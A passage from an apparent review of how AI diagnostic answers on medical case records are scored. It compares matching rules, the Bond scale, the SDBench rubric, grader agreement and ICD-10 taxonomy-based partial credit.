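| Broader diagnoses | 55% | *CaRT* |
| Both | 65% | *How to Evaluate Medical AI* |

A policy that accepts broader answers also needs a limit, or "disease" would match every diagnosis. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations, accepts "pneumonia" for community-acquired pneumonia but rejects a vague category such as "infection". It also accepts "stroke" for ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, provided the answer doesn't imply bleeding. The pneumonia rule seems harmless, but the stroke rule is harder to defend because the accepted answer may leave out what the doctor most needs to know. Drugs that dissolve clots can help a patient with a blocked artery but can kill one who is bleeding into the brain.

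### Compound diagnoses

Many confirmed diagnoses in CPCs have several parts. For example, "regional myocarditis due to infection with *Listeria monocytogenes*", from the GPT-4 study, includes a disease (myocarditis), a site (one region of the heart muscle) and a cause (a bacterium that people usually catch from food). Others also include a complication, such as heart failure.

GPT-4 listed ten diagnoses for the *Listeria* patient. Six contained the word "myocarditis", but none mentioned *Listeria*. Kanjee and colleagues graded the list as very close but not exact, so the case counted as a miss in their inclusion figure. An evaluator who checked only for myocarditis would have counted it as a hit.

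How close the list was depends on what matters to the patient. GPT-4's first entry was Lyme carditis, which, like the confirmed diagnosis, is a bacterial infection of the heart. But ceftriaxone, a standard antibiotic for severe Lyme carditis, doesn't work against *Listeria*, so a doctor who treated the first entry could have left the actual infection untreated.

The main noun in a diagnosis is not always the important part. One confirmed diagnosis used by Nori and colleagues was "Neonatal hypoglycaemia due to a biologically active teratoma". Hypoglycaemia means low blood sugar, which a simple blood test can detect. The hard part is finding the tumour that causes it. An AI that put just "neonatal hypoglycaemia" at the top of its list would match the first half of the confirmed diagnosis but would have done almost none of the diagnostic work.

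Cutting off everything after "due to" is therefore risky. In *CaRT*, a language model extracts the diagnosis from each answer before the comparison, and one worked example shortens "Chronic bronchitis due to long-term smoking" to "Chronic bronchitis", which loses little. But the same shortening would reduce the *Listeria* case to "regional myocarditis", and a doctor couldn't tell from that name that the patient needs antibiotics.

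Requiring every part can be unfair too. The final diagnosis in a 2021 CPC was "pregnancy-associated myocardial infarction, probably due to spontaneous coronary-artery dissection". A coronary-artery dissection is a tear in the wall of an artery that supplies the heart. If the list had to include the dissection, a model that left it out would be marked wrong for omitting a cause that the hospital's own doctors considered only probable.

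### Three matching rules

Most of these choices follow one of three rules. Under an identity rule, the listed diagnosis must be the confirmed diagnosis or a synonym, and must include all its parts. Under a same-disease rule, it must name the same disease, and may leave out details but not contradict them. Under a same-treatment rule, it must be close enough to the confirmed diagnosis that a doctor acting on it would start the right treatment.

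Here are the three rules applied to four possible answers for the *Listeria* patient. Viral myocarditis was on GPT-4's list, and the other three are invented.

| Listed diagnosis | Identity | Same disease | Same treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal myocarditis caused by *Listeria* | match | match | match |
| Myocarditis | no | match | no |
| Viral myocarditis | no | no | no |
| *Listeria* bloodstream infection | no | no | match |

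"Myocarditis" names the right disease but gives no reason to use antibiotics, since many cases are viral. "*Listeria* bloodstream infection" misses the inflamed heart but would lead a doctor to the right antibiotics, though perhaps for too short a course. The same-disease and same-treatment rules each accept two of the four answers, but not the same two, so the treatment rule isn't just a more lenient disease rule. Switching between them can change which cases a model gets right even if the total stays the same.

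Requiring both names to refer to the same disease suits researchers who want a count that others can reproduce. It also suits inherited diseases, where the exact subtype may determine which relatives are at risk. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, the researchers used standard vocabularies such as ICD-10 to decide in advance which synonyms to accept. Two raters then applied these criteria, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.95.

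Requiring identity gives no credit to useful answers that are less specific than the confirmed diagnosis. The study of rare bone and joint diseases describes this as an important limitation of its own rule, because an answer that gets only the broad disease family right may still lead to a specialist referral or a targeted genetic test. Requiring identity also makes the difficulty of a case depend on how much detail the case record happened to include. For the same patient, "myocarditis" would be an easier target than the full *Listeria* diagnosis.

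The same-disease rule is usually a better fit for teaching or for a general comparison of diagnostic knowledge. A student who writes "pneumonia" for community-acquired pneumonia has understood the case. But the evaluator has to decide which word names the disease, and this isn't always obvious, as in the teratoma case. The rule also accepts "stroke" for ischaemic stroke, even though leaving out "ischaemic" could be dangerous in an emergency.

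The same-treatment rule comes closest to what a doctor needs from a decision aid. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, used physicians' judgments of this kind for 392 cases. The physicians accepted a diagnosis if it matched the confirmed diagnosis with acceptable specificity, or was close enough that appropriate treatment would start without endangering the patient. Nori and colleagues similarly accept answers that would leave the patient's management largely unchanged.

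How closely two diagnoses must match depends on the clinical setting. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician checked 200 of a language model's verdicts and agreed with 96.5% of them. Most of the disagreements were about how specific the diagnosis had to be. One disputed pair was "possible lung infection or tumor progression" and "pneumonia". The paper describes this match as arguably acceptable in an emergency department, where a working diagnosis may be enough to admit the patient and start care. An oncologist planning the next month of treatment would need to know whether the tumour has grown.

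Treatment is a poor guide when very different diseases share a drug. Doctors give glucocorticoids, which suppress inflammation, for sarcoidosis, several kinds of vasculitis and many other conditions. If the evaluator looked only at the first prescription, a list of ten inflammatory diseases would almost always contain a match. The physicians' rule in the work by Hirosawa and colleagues helps prevent this by also requiring the diagnosis to be close to the confirmed one, but evaluators must then decide what "close" means. The study's two physicians agreed on 88.9% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76, which is good but lower than the 0.95 under the identity rule. The two studies used different cases and models, so the rule may not explain the whole difference, but rules that require more clinical judgement usually lead to more disagreement.

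### More than one confirmed diagnosis

It isn't always clear whether a patient has one disease or two. Another CPC from 2021 ended with "*Staphylococcus aureus* bacteremia and infection of a vascular graft". One could read this as two diagnoses or as a single infection in both the blood and an artificial blood vessel.

In the DeepSeek-R1 study, two of the 100 cases had a two-part final diagnosis, and R1 gave only one part. Chan and colleagues counted both cases as incorrect. Accepting one correct part would have raised top-1 accuracy from 35% to 37%, if the parts R1 gave were right.

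In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) accept any one of several confirmed diagnoses as correct. Their test imitates an oral examination in which the model has to ask for the patient's history and test results. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* is more lenient still. The model gives three diagnoses, any of which may match any of the patient's primary diagnoses, and a broader related category is enough.

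Accepting any one of a patient's diagnoses can give a very different score from requiring all of them. Suppose a patient has two diseases and a model has a 60% chance of naming each, independently of the other. The chance of naming at least one is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, while the chance of naming both is 0.6², or 36%. Patients with several diseases are therefore easier to score on than patients with one if any diagnosis is accepted, and harder if all are required.

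A third option is to count how many of the diagnoses the model found. *CLIMB* (2026), a test of patients with several conditions at once, records the number of correct diagnoses in each case. *EarlyDx* pairs each listed diagnosis with at most one confirmed diagnosis and calculates two figures from the number of pairs, m:

precision = m / (number of listed diagnoses)

recall = m / (number of confirmed diagnoses)

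Wrong entries in the list lower precision, and leaving out a disease the patient has lowers recall. The one-to-one pairing also prevents a single broad answer from earning credit for two diseases.

One patient in *MeDxAgent* shows how the policies differ. He had two confirmed diagnoses, an inflammatory mass in the liver and an inflamed pancreas, both due to IgG4-related disease, an immune condition that can affect many organs. After fifteen questions the model ranked IgG4-related inflammation of the bile ducts first, the liver mass second and "autoimmune pancreatitis" third. (The simulated patient had already mentioned both confirmed diagnoses in answer to the sixth question.)

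At top-1, the list is a miss even if one correct diagnosis is enough. At top-2, it is a hit if either diagnosis counts and a miss if both are required. The top three entries include both, so recall is 100% and precision is 67%. But the confirmed autoimmune pancreatitis was type 1, the IgG4-related kind, and "autoimmune pancreatitis" is a broader name. If broader names are rejected, recall falls to 50% and precision to 33%. If conditions with the same treatment count as matches, even the first entry could pass, because glucocorticoids are the usual first treatment for all three conditions.

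In *CaRT*, an answer that joins two diagnoses with "and" or "with" is correct if either one matches, while an answer that joins them with "or" is always wrong. A model that is uncertain between two skin conditions would therefore score better by answering that the patient has both.

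## Graded scales for how close a list comes

Under a yes-or-no matching rule, a list with the right disease but the wrong bacterium can score the same as a list with nothing relevant. Graded scales give partial credit for a near miss. Several of the CPC studies use the Bond scale, which is older than the language models they grade.

### Where the Bond scale comes from

Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, tested computer programs that turn a patient's symptoms and test results into a list of possible diagnoses. They found 23 programs, kept the four that met their criteria, and had medical students enter the findings from 20 cases. Some cases came from the NEJM and the rest from a self-assessment course for physicians. A list scored 5 if it contained the exact diagnosis and less if it did not. The two best programs, Isabel and DXplain, both averaged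 3.45, while Diagnosis Pro averaged 2.65 and PEPID 1.70.

The scale has five grades, 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no grade 1. The abstract of the 2012 paper describes the scores as running from one through five, but the paper's results only make sense if the lowest grade is 0. PEPID's mean score over 20 cases was 1.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 2.69. If the lowest grade were 1, the interval for that mean and number of cases could be no wider than about 0.97 to 2.43.

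McDuff and colleagues used a similar scale for their PaLM 2 study but labelled the bottom grade 1 instead of 0, which raises a model's mean score by the share of its lists in that grade. If 15% of the lists contain nothing close to the confirmed diagnosis, the mean rises by 0.15. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) and *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) both use the original grades of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

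### One example of each grade

Kanjee and colleagues published one of GPT-4's lists for every grade.

| Grade | The list includes | Confirmed diagnosis | GPT-4's first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the actual diagnosis | Encephalitis due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease |
| 4 | something very close, but not exact | Regional myocarditis due to *Listeria monocytogenes* | Lyme carditis |
| 3 | something closely related that might have helped | *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae* infection | Streptococcal cellulitis, possibly with necrotizing fasciitis |
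| 2 | something related, but unlikely to help | Cerebral amyloid angiopathy–related inflammation | Autoimmune encephalitis |
| 0 | nothing close | Anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis | Coccidioidomycosis (Valley fever) |

Few doctors would quarrel with the 5, but a reasonable doctor could dispute each of the others.

The *Listeria* and *Erysipelothrix* lists both failed by leaving out the right bacterium. Eight of the nine entries on the *Erysipelothrix* list were bacterial infections, mostly of the skin and the tissue under it. The grades may differ because of how the hospital worded the confirmed diagnoses. One includes both a heart condition and a bacterium, so a list can get half of it right, while the other includes only the bacterium.

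A doctor thinking about treatment might reverse the two grades. Penicillin and related antibiotics, which doctors use for streptococcal cellulitis, also work against *Erysipelothrix*, whereas ceftriaxone for Lyme carditis would leave *Listeria* untreated. But the fourth entry on the *Listeria* list was bacterial endocarditis, for which the standard test is a blood culture. That test can also grow *Listeria*, so a doctor following the list might still have found the answer.

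The grade of 2, "unlikely to be helpful," looks too low, and a 3 would be easy to defend. In cerebral amyloid angiopathy–related inflammation, amyloid protein that has built up in the walls of the brain's blood vessels triggers inflammation. Doctors usually treat it with glucocorticoids, which are also a common first treatment for the top two entries on GPT-4's list, autoimmune encephalitis and vasculitis of the central nervous system. A brain biopsy to check for vasculitis could also reveal the amyloid.

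The 0 is also debatable. Dermatomyositis is an autoimmune disease of the skin and muscles, and the anti-MDA5 form, named after an antibody in the patient's blood, often damages the lungs. GPT-4 put a fungal infection first, but its list also included lupus and mixed connective tissue disease. Both are in the same family of autoimmune diseases as dermatomyositis, and mixed connective tissue disease can also inflame the muscles. A grader who thought them "related, but unlikely to help" would give a 2. Because the scale skips 1, that disagreement changes the score by two points, twice as much as a disagreement between 2 and 3.

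### Rank, length and wrong entries

A list gets the grade of its closest entry. If g(d) is the grade that entry d would earn alone, then

Bond grade = the largest g(d) on the list

Adding an entry can therefore raise the grade but never lower it, which is why allenlimd objects to using the scale without a limit on list length. The order of the entries doesn't affect the grade either. In the GPT-4 study, 18 lists got full marks even though their first diagnosis was wrong.

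*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* also uses a scale that runs to 5, but its scale accounts for order and omissions. A list gets 1 if it leaves out a critical diagnosis or a dangerous mimic that the evidence already pointed to, and 2 if it includes a relevant diagnosis but orders the candidates badly. Suppose a patient with a sudden, severe headache turns out to have migraine. A list that includes migraine but not bleeding around the brain would score 5 on the Bond scale and 1 on this one. The score of 1 is closer to how a supervising doctor would judge the list. But this scale takes more work to apply, because graders have to decide which diagnoses were critical at each stage of each case, whereas the Bond scale requires only the confirmed diagnosis.

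### Averaging the grades

The Bond grades are ordinal, which means that only their order is meaningful. A 4 is better than a 3, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. Anyone who averages the grades is assuming that these steps are equal.

Kanjee and colleagues reported a mean score of 4.2 out of 5 and a median of 5 for GPT-4. The confirmed diagnosis appeared in 64% of the lists, and 73% contained either that diagnosis or something very close. The mean is 84% of the maximum score, which is higher than either percentage partly because the remaining 19 lists, which scored 3 or less, still contributed roughly 15% of all the points.

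The points assigned to each grade can determine which model scores higher. Suppose two models each write lists for ten patients. Model A includes the exact diagnosis in seven lists and has nothing close in the other three. Model B never includes the exact diagnosis, but it includes a very close one in six lists and a closely related one in the other four.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | seven 5s, three 0s | six 4s, four 3s |
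| Mean | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Mean if the bottom grade is 1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Exact diagnosis on the list | 70% | 0% |

Model B wins with the original labels and model A wins with the ones McDuff and colleagues used.

The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 is a real, less extreme case of an average hiding a difference. Both models had a mean of 4.2, although R1 included the confirmed diagnosis in only 48% of cases. For the means to come out equal, R1's other 52 lists must have averaged about 3.5, while GPT-4's other 25 averaged about 2.8. Either R1's misses were closer or its graders were readier to call a miss "very close", and since different teams graded the two models, there is no way to tell which. Chan and colleagues describe the two models' scores as equivalent, which is true of the means but not of how often each model found the diagnosis. (They give the spread of R1's scores as 0.10,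 which can't be a standard deviation when about half the scores are 5 and the mean is 4.2. It is probably a standard error, and would then imply a standard deviation of about 1.)

One can compare two models without averaging their grades by counting the cases on which each did better. Brodeur and colleagues did this for the 70 cases from the GPT-4 study. OpenAI's o1-preview did better on 17 cases, GPT-4 did better on 5, and they tied on 48. The count uses only the order of the grades, but it doesn't show how much better each winning list was. Two of the three physicians who helped grade GPT-4's lists also graded o1-preview's, so a change of graders probably explains little of the result.

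*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* still uses an average for its main physician comparison, the mean difference in Bond grade between a diagnostic system, liteOdyssey, and a baseline on the same 120 cases. Because both are graded on the same cases, differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. But an improvement from 0 to 2 counts twice as much as one from 4 to 5, even though only the second puts the confirmed diagnosis on the list. Publishing the number of lists at each grade avoids this problem and lets readers apply their own weights.

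### The SDBench rubric for a single answer

Nori and colleagues grade a single diagnosis rather than a list. In their test, SDBench, a model starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of a CPC, asks questions, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. A second language model grades that diagnosis from 1 to 5, using a rubric written by physicians. The rubric compares it with the confirmed diagnosis on the core disease, its cause, its site in the body, how specific the name is and whether any part is missing.

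| Grade | Answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clinically identical to the confirmed diagnosis, or a more specific version of it, with nothing unrelated or incorrect added |
| 4 | Right core disease, but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong; management would stay largely the same |
| 3 | Right general category, but a major error in cause, site or specificity, or an unrelated diagnosis added to a correct one |
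| 2 | Only superficial features in common, such as a symptom without its cause |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; acting on the answer would probably harm the patient |

Answers graded 4 or 5 count as correct because the patient's management would remain largely unchanged. Accuracy is then the percentage of cases answered correctly, so nobody has to decide how much a 3 is worth compared with a 5.

SDBench's scores look like Bond grades but mean different things. GPT-4's list for the *Listeria* patient scored 4 on the Bond scale. If GPT-4 had given its first entry, Lyme carditis, as its final answer in SDBench, it would have scored 3 for a major error in the cause or 2 for naming a different disease in the same category, and either score counts as wrong. SDBench isn't necessarily stricter overall, because it lets the model order tests before answering and accepts an answer with a missing detail.

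The rubric also covers two kinds of answer that simpler matching rules handle badly. "Neonatal hypoglycaemia" would score 2 for the baby whose low blood sugar came from a tumour, because it gives the symptom without the cause. An answer that combines a correct diagnosis with an unrelated one scores 3, which is below the cut-off, so a model can't improve its chances by naming two diseases in one answer. The Bond scale has no such penalty, and one would make little sense there, since a differential is supposed to include diseases that the patient turns out not to have.

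An answer can fit both grade 3 and grade 4. Suppose the answer for the patient with anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis had been just "dermatomyositis". The core disease is correct and a qualifier is missing, which fits grade 4. But the anti-MDA5 form can destroy the lungs within weeks, so a doctor who knew the patient had it would look for lung disease straight away and might combine several drugs from the start. Grade 3 is for errors that would alter the work-up or the prognosis, and this omission could alter both. One grader could reasonably give a 4 and another a 3, and in SDBench that difference decides whether the case counts as solved.

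A cut-off based on treatment also depends on which treatments exist. If doctors treat two forms of a disease with the same drug, an answer that confuses them may pass. If researchers later develop a drug for only one form, the same answer to the same case should fail.

### Combining rank and precision in one score

*Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* (Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots and 23 physicians on 80 cases from a children's hospital in Turin. For each case, they had to name one main diagnosis and two alternatives. The score depended on where the correct diagnosis appeared and how precisely the answer named it.

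| | Main diagnosis | One of the two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 1 | 0.75 |
| Correct but imprecise | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An answer with no correct diagnosis scored 0. Unlike the Bond scale, this one gives a higher score for putting the right disease first, and its limit of three diagnoses prevents padding. The size of each deduction reflects a judgement about how serious the fault is. An answer loses 0.25 for naming the right disease only as an alternative and 0.5 for naming it imprecisely.

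The scale can produce odd results because an imprecise main diagnosis can score lower than a wrong one with the correct disease listed as an alternative. One of the 80 children had osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. Suppose one doctor's main diagnosis is "bone tumour", and another's is osteomyelitis, a bone infection, with osteosarcoma as an alternative. The first doctor would probably score 0.5 and the second 0.75. Yet the first would be likely to refer the child to a cancer specialist at once, while the second might start with antibiotics. Del Monte and colleagues wanted their scale to avoid penalising imprecise answers that still showed adequate reasoning, and half a point is better than none.

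Adding up the points for all 80 cases hides more detail. The best chatbot, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 72.5 out of 80, or 91%. It was completely wrong in four cases, so it lost another 3.5 points on the other 76. If it lost a quarter-point on each of 14 answers, those answers had the correct diagnosis only as an alternative, and the main diagnosis was precisely right in 62 cases. If it lost the points in the largest possible amounts, only five of the 76 answers were imperfect, and the main diagnosis was fully right in 71. The same total could therefore mean a top-1 accuracy from 78% to 89%.

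The paediatric emergency physicians' average of about 61 points, well below GPT-4o's, has the same ambiguity. They may have missed more diagnoses, or they may have recognised the diseases but written shorter, less specific names. The difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, because a tool that finds diseases the doctors overlooked is worth much more than one that only supplies fuller names. Del Monte and colleagues also chart how often each chatbot received each grade, which is more informative than the total.

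### How often physicians agree on a grade

As in the GPT-4 study, Chan and colleagues had two physicians grade every list separately and a third settle their differences. Brodeur and colleagues had the two graders of the CPC lists discuss the case until they agreed.

| Study | Lists graded | Identical grades | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanjee and colleagues, GPT-4 | 70 | 66% | 0.57 |
| Chan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 72% | 0.565 |
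| Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview on CPCs | 143 | 84% | 0.66 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency patients | 911 | 54% | 0.51 |

The rare-disease study had a similar level of disagreement. A third physician had to settle 66 of 240 grades, so the first two agreed on about 73%.

The graders of o1-preview may have reached 84% agreement because the model included the confirmed diagnosis on 78% of its lists, not because they were more careful. It is easier to agree that a diagnosis is on a list than to agree on how close a near miss comes. Lists for emergency patients were much harder to grade, perhaps because the patients' records are messier than published teaching cases and their final diagnoses are less clear-cut.

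The kappas aren't all comparable either. For the CPC lists, Brodeur and colleagues used a linear-weighted kappa, in which a disagreement counts for more the further apart the two grades are, so a 4 against a 5 lowers the kappa only a little and a 0 against a 5 lowers it the most. They must have used a weighted kappa for the emergency patients too, because 54% agreement would give an ordinary kappa of only about 0.43 if two graders spread their grades evenly over five options and so agreed by chance 20% of the time. Favouring some grades over others would normally lower it further.

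Kanjee and colleagues call theirs simply a Cohen's kappa, but it looks high for an unweighted one. In the end 64% of GPT-4's lists got a 5. If both physicians had given 5s at that rate, they would have agreed on a 5 by chance in 0.64², or 41%, of cases, and an unweighted kappa could not have exceeded

(0.66 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.42

The published figure is 0.57. It may also be weighted, or the physicians' initial grades may have differed considerably from the final ones. In either case, the difference between 0.57 and 0.66 is a poor basis for concluding that one pair of physicians was more reliable than the other.

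Disagreement on this scale matters most when two models have similar scores. In the GPT-4 study, the two physicians differed on 24 of the 70 lists, by at least one point each time. Using the higher grade for those lists rather than the lower would have raised the mean by at least 24/70, or 0.34. Kanjee and colleagues compare GPT-4's mean of 4.2 with 3.8 for an earlier version of one of the programs that Bond and colleagues tested. The best overall mean in the 2012 study was 3.45, so the 3.8 presumably covers only some of its cases. The choice of grades could therefore move GPT-4's mean by nearly as much as its lead over a program more than ten years older. The two systems were also tested on different cases and graded by different people.

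A difference in strictness between two teams of graders is more troublesome than random disagreement within one team. Suppose a share p of a model's lists deserve to count as correct, the graders wrongly reject a share b of those, and they wrongly accept a share a of the rest. The accuracy they report is

reported accuracy = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a

Suppose two models each produce a good list in 60% of cases, and a different team grades each model. Both teams wrongly reject 5% of the good lists, but one wrongly accepts 5% of the bad lists and the other 20%. The reported accuracies would be 59% and 65%. The six-point gap comes entirely from the graders, and adding more cases wouldn't shrink it.

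If the same physicians grade both models without knowing which is which, the error rates a and b should be about the same for both. The reported gap is then the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b), so grading errors shrink a real difference but can't create one on average. If a and b are both 10%, a true lead of ten points would appear as eight.

In the emergency experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the two graders were asked to guess whether each list came from a person or an AI, and they nearly always answered that they couldn't tell. At triage, o1 led the two competing physicians by nine and thirteen of the 76 patients, which random grading errors are unlikely to explain. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients. The graders gave different grades to 46% of the lists, so that lead could easily have been reversed.

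## Partial credit from disease taxonomies

Physicians often disagree about how close an incorrect diagnosis is to the confirmed one, and two teams of graders may apply different standards. A program can award partial credit in their place by using a taxonomy, which lists disease names and codes and places specific diseases under broader groups. The evaluator gives each diagnosis a code, then measures how close the codes are in the taxonomy. By this measure, influenza is close to pneumonia and far from migraine.

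ICD-10 is the taxonomy usually chosen. Lim and colleagues built their H-DDx scoring method on it and describe it as a tree with four levels. Each level has an entry that includes influenza.

| Level | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | J00–J99 | Diseases of the respiratory system |
| Section | J09–J18 | Influenza and pneumonia |
| Category | J11 | Influenza, virus not identified |
| Subcategory | J11.1 | The same, with respiratory symptoms other than pneumonia |

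Some diseases have fewer levels. Bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways, is coded J47 and has no subcategory in the international version. The American version, ICD-10-CM, has more levels. In an example from *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025), muscle spasm of the back (M62.830) is on the sixth level.

### From a disease name to a code

Models write disease names rather than codes, so a scorer must first match each diagnosis to a code. Lim and colleagues use an encoder to find the 15 ICD-10 names closest in meaning to the diagnosis. They then give GPT-4o the diagnosis and the 15 candidates, and it picks one.

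Clinicians coded 101 diagnoses by hand to check the method. Taking the closest name gave the right code for 71.3% of them, and letting GPT-4o choose from 15 candidates raised this to 93.1%. The right code was among the candidates 99% of the time, so at least six of the seven remaining errors came from GPT-4o choosing the wrong one.

Lim and colleagues argue that these errors hardly matter because every wrong code was correct one level up, but this is false for three of the seven errors they list. In two of them, drug-induced acute kidney injury received a code from a different section of the chapter. In the third, GPT-4o matched "transient fatigue" to heat fatigue, which ICD-10 files under injuries and poisoning, while ordinary fatigue is in the chapter for symptoms. A few such errors won't change an average over hundreds of patients much, but one can turn an exact match into a score of zero.

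### Scoring shared ancestors

Once every diagnosis has a code, H-DDx adds all the broader groups above it, up to the chapter. Let C be the set of codes and groups for the diagnoses that count as correct, and Ĉ the set for the model's list. A group enters a set only once, however many diagnoses fall under it. For one patient,

hierarchical precision = |C ∩ Ĉ| / |Ĉ|

hierarchical recall = |C ∩ Ĉ| / |C|

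where |C ∩ Ĉ| is the number of codes and groups that the two sets share. Lim and colleagues average precision and recall over all patients and combine the two averages into a score called HDF1:

HDF1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the confirmed diagnosis is influenza, J11.1, so that C has four members.

| The model's list | Members of Ĉ | Shared with C | Precision | Recall | HDF1 |
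|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza (J11.1) | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pneumonia (J18.9) | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Influenza and four kinds of pneumonia | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Influenza, typhoid, bacterial meningitis, endocarditis, lupus | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A list containing only pneumonia misses the diagnosis but gets half credit, because pneumonia shares influenza's section and chapter. The last list includes influenza, so its top-5 accuracy is perfect, but it scores only 0.33 because the other four diseases come from four different chapters and each adds four codes that influenza doesn't share. Like a fixed penalty for each entry, this scoring discourages listing dangerous diseases such as meningitis as a precaution.

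### A reference list or a single diagnosis

HDF1 was designed to score a model's list against a whole differential rather than a single diagnosis. Lim and colleagues took their reference differentials from DDXPlus, a collection of 1.3 million synthetic patients whose records each contain a differential as well as the patient's actual disease. If the reference differential held the same five diseases as the last row of the table, that row would score 1.00, and pneumonia alone would fall to 0.17.

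One of their published cases, a 48-year-old woman with bronchiectasis, shows how much this matters. GPT-4o's list included bronchiectasis. MediPhi, a small model that Microsoft trained on medical text, left it out but named bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer, three of the five diseases on the reference list. The last row below shows how the same two lists score against bronchiectasis alone.

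| | GPT-4o | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchiectasis on the list | yes | no |
| Diseases shared with the reference list | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| HDF1 against the reference list | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| HDF1 against bronchiectasis alone | 0.32 | 0.22 |

With one confirmed diagnosis, the order of the two models reverses. The reference list accounts for almost all of MediPhi's lead in this case, since counting shared diseases without the taxonomy gives nearly the same result (0.20 and 0.60). Lim and colleagues instead attribute MediPhi's higher score to the taxonomy, pointing out that pneumonia and bronchitis are in the same chapter as bronchiectasis.

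(The published scores come out only if five-character American codes such as R04.89, for bleeding in the lungs, count as having five levels. A wrong entry therefore costs more when its code is more detailed. GPT-4o's bleeding entry added five members to its set and its pulmonary embolism only three.)

The reference lists also have weaknesses. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) reports that DDXPlus was synthesised from a proprietary automatic diagnosis system, so its reference differentials did not come from doctors who saw a patient. The codes can also be wrong. In another of the published cases, the correct answer is lupus but its code is given as M34, which is systemic sclerosis in ICD-10, instead of M32. A model that answered "lupus" with the right code would have earned only partial credit for that diagnosis.

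An evaluator who has just one confirmed diagnosis can drop precision and score only the closest entry. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Assistant*, do this for a Baidu model that suggests questions for doctors to ask. For each confirmed diagnosis they find the most similar code on the list and average the results:

recall = average over confirmed diagnoses of (highest similarity to any entry)

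Similarity falls in steps of 0.2, from 1.0 for identical codes to 0 for unrelated ones. Pneumonia would score 0.4 for the influenza patient, and any list that contained influenza would score 1.0. Extra entries can never lower the score, so this measure needs a limit on list length, as the Bond scale does. Guo and colleagues also report precision, but treat recall as their main result.

After five rounds of questions, Dr. Assistant had a recall of 0.51 on 242 patients, compared with 0.47 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Because this score averages partial credit, 0.51 could mean that about half the diagnoses were exactly right or that all of them were moderately close.

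### How the ranking of models changed

MediPhi ranked 20th of the 22 models by top-5 accuracy (66.6%) but second by HDF1 (0.353), behind Claude Sonnet 4. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Lim and colleagues conclude that conventional accuracy undervalues models with medical training, although MedGemma, the other medical model tested, rose just one place under HDF1.

The HDF1 scores were so close together that small differences moved models many places in the ranking. MediPhi was 0.003 ahead of GPT-4o in third place, and ten of the 22 models scored between 0.321 and 0.331. Qwen3-235B fell ten places but would have regained eight of them with a score 0.01 higher. With 730 patients, gaps of that size may well be noise.

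MediPhi's rise is harder to dismiss, because it scored 0.034 above Phi-3.5-mini, the general model it was made from. But on a scale of 0 to 100, medical training raised its score by 5.7 points for respiratory diseases and lowered it by 3.4 for infectious diseases. The test had more than twice as many respiratory diagnoses as infectious ones, so a different mix of patients could have given MediPhi a lower rank. MediPhi also left the patient's actual disease off a third of its lists, compared with a fifth for GPT-4o, so a hospital that wanted a reminder of the right disease would have little reason to prefer MediPhi.

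### Credit for the right chapter

Lim and colleagues also calculated HDF1 separately for each level of ICD-10. The models scored about 60% on chapters, 40% on sections, 30% on categories and 10% to 20% on subcategories. The researchers take this as evidence that models often get the broad clinical picture right even when they miss the exact disease.

Chiu, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, found an even larger difference between levels on real cases. They asked Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2 and GPT-4 for five diagnoses for each of 104 consecutive CPCs from July 2020 to June 2023. A model was right if any of its five diagnoses matched the confirmed one at the chosen level. GPT-4 was right in 31.7% of cases by category and 71.2% by chapter. Both scores used the same lists, so the 39.5-point difference comes entirely from the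 scoring rule.

With five entries, matching a chapter is not difficult. The five most common chapters among the confirmed diagnoses account for 67 of the 104 cases, so using the same list for every patient, with one disease from each of those chapters, would have scored 64%. GPT-4's score of 71.2% was about seven points higher than that, Claude 2's was two points higher and Bard's was one point higher. Choosing the five chapters requires knowing roughly what CPCs are about, but earlier years of the series would probably show that.

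Chiu, Ko and colleagues take the chapter figures to imply that the models can reason across complex findings. That seems too generous, given that the fixed list scored 64%. Their other results suggest that the models instead tended to list related diseases, often from the wrong group. On average, 2.4 of GPT-4's five entries came from the same chapter, but only 1.4 came from the chapter of the confirmed diagnosis.

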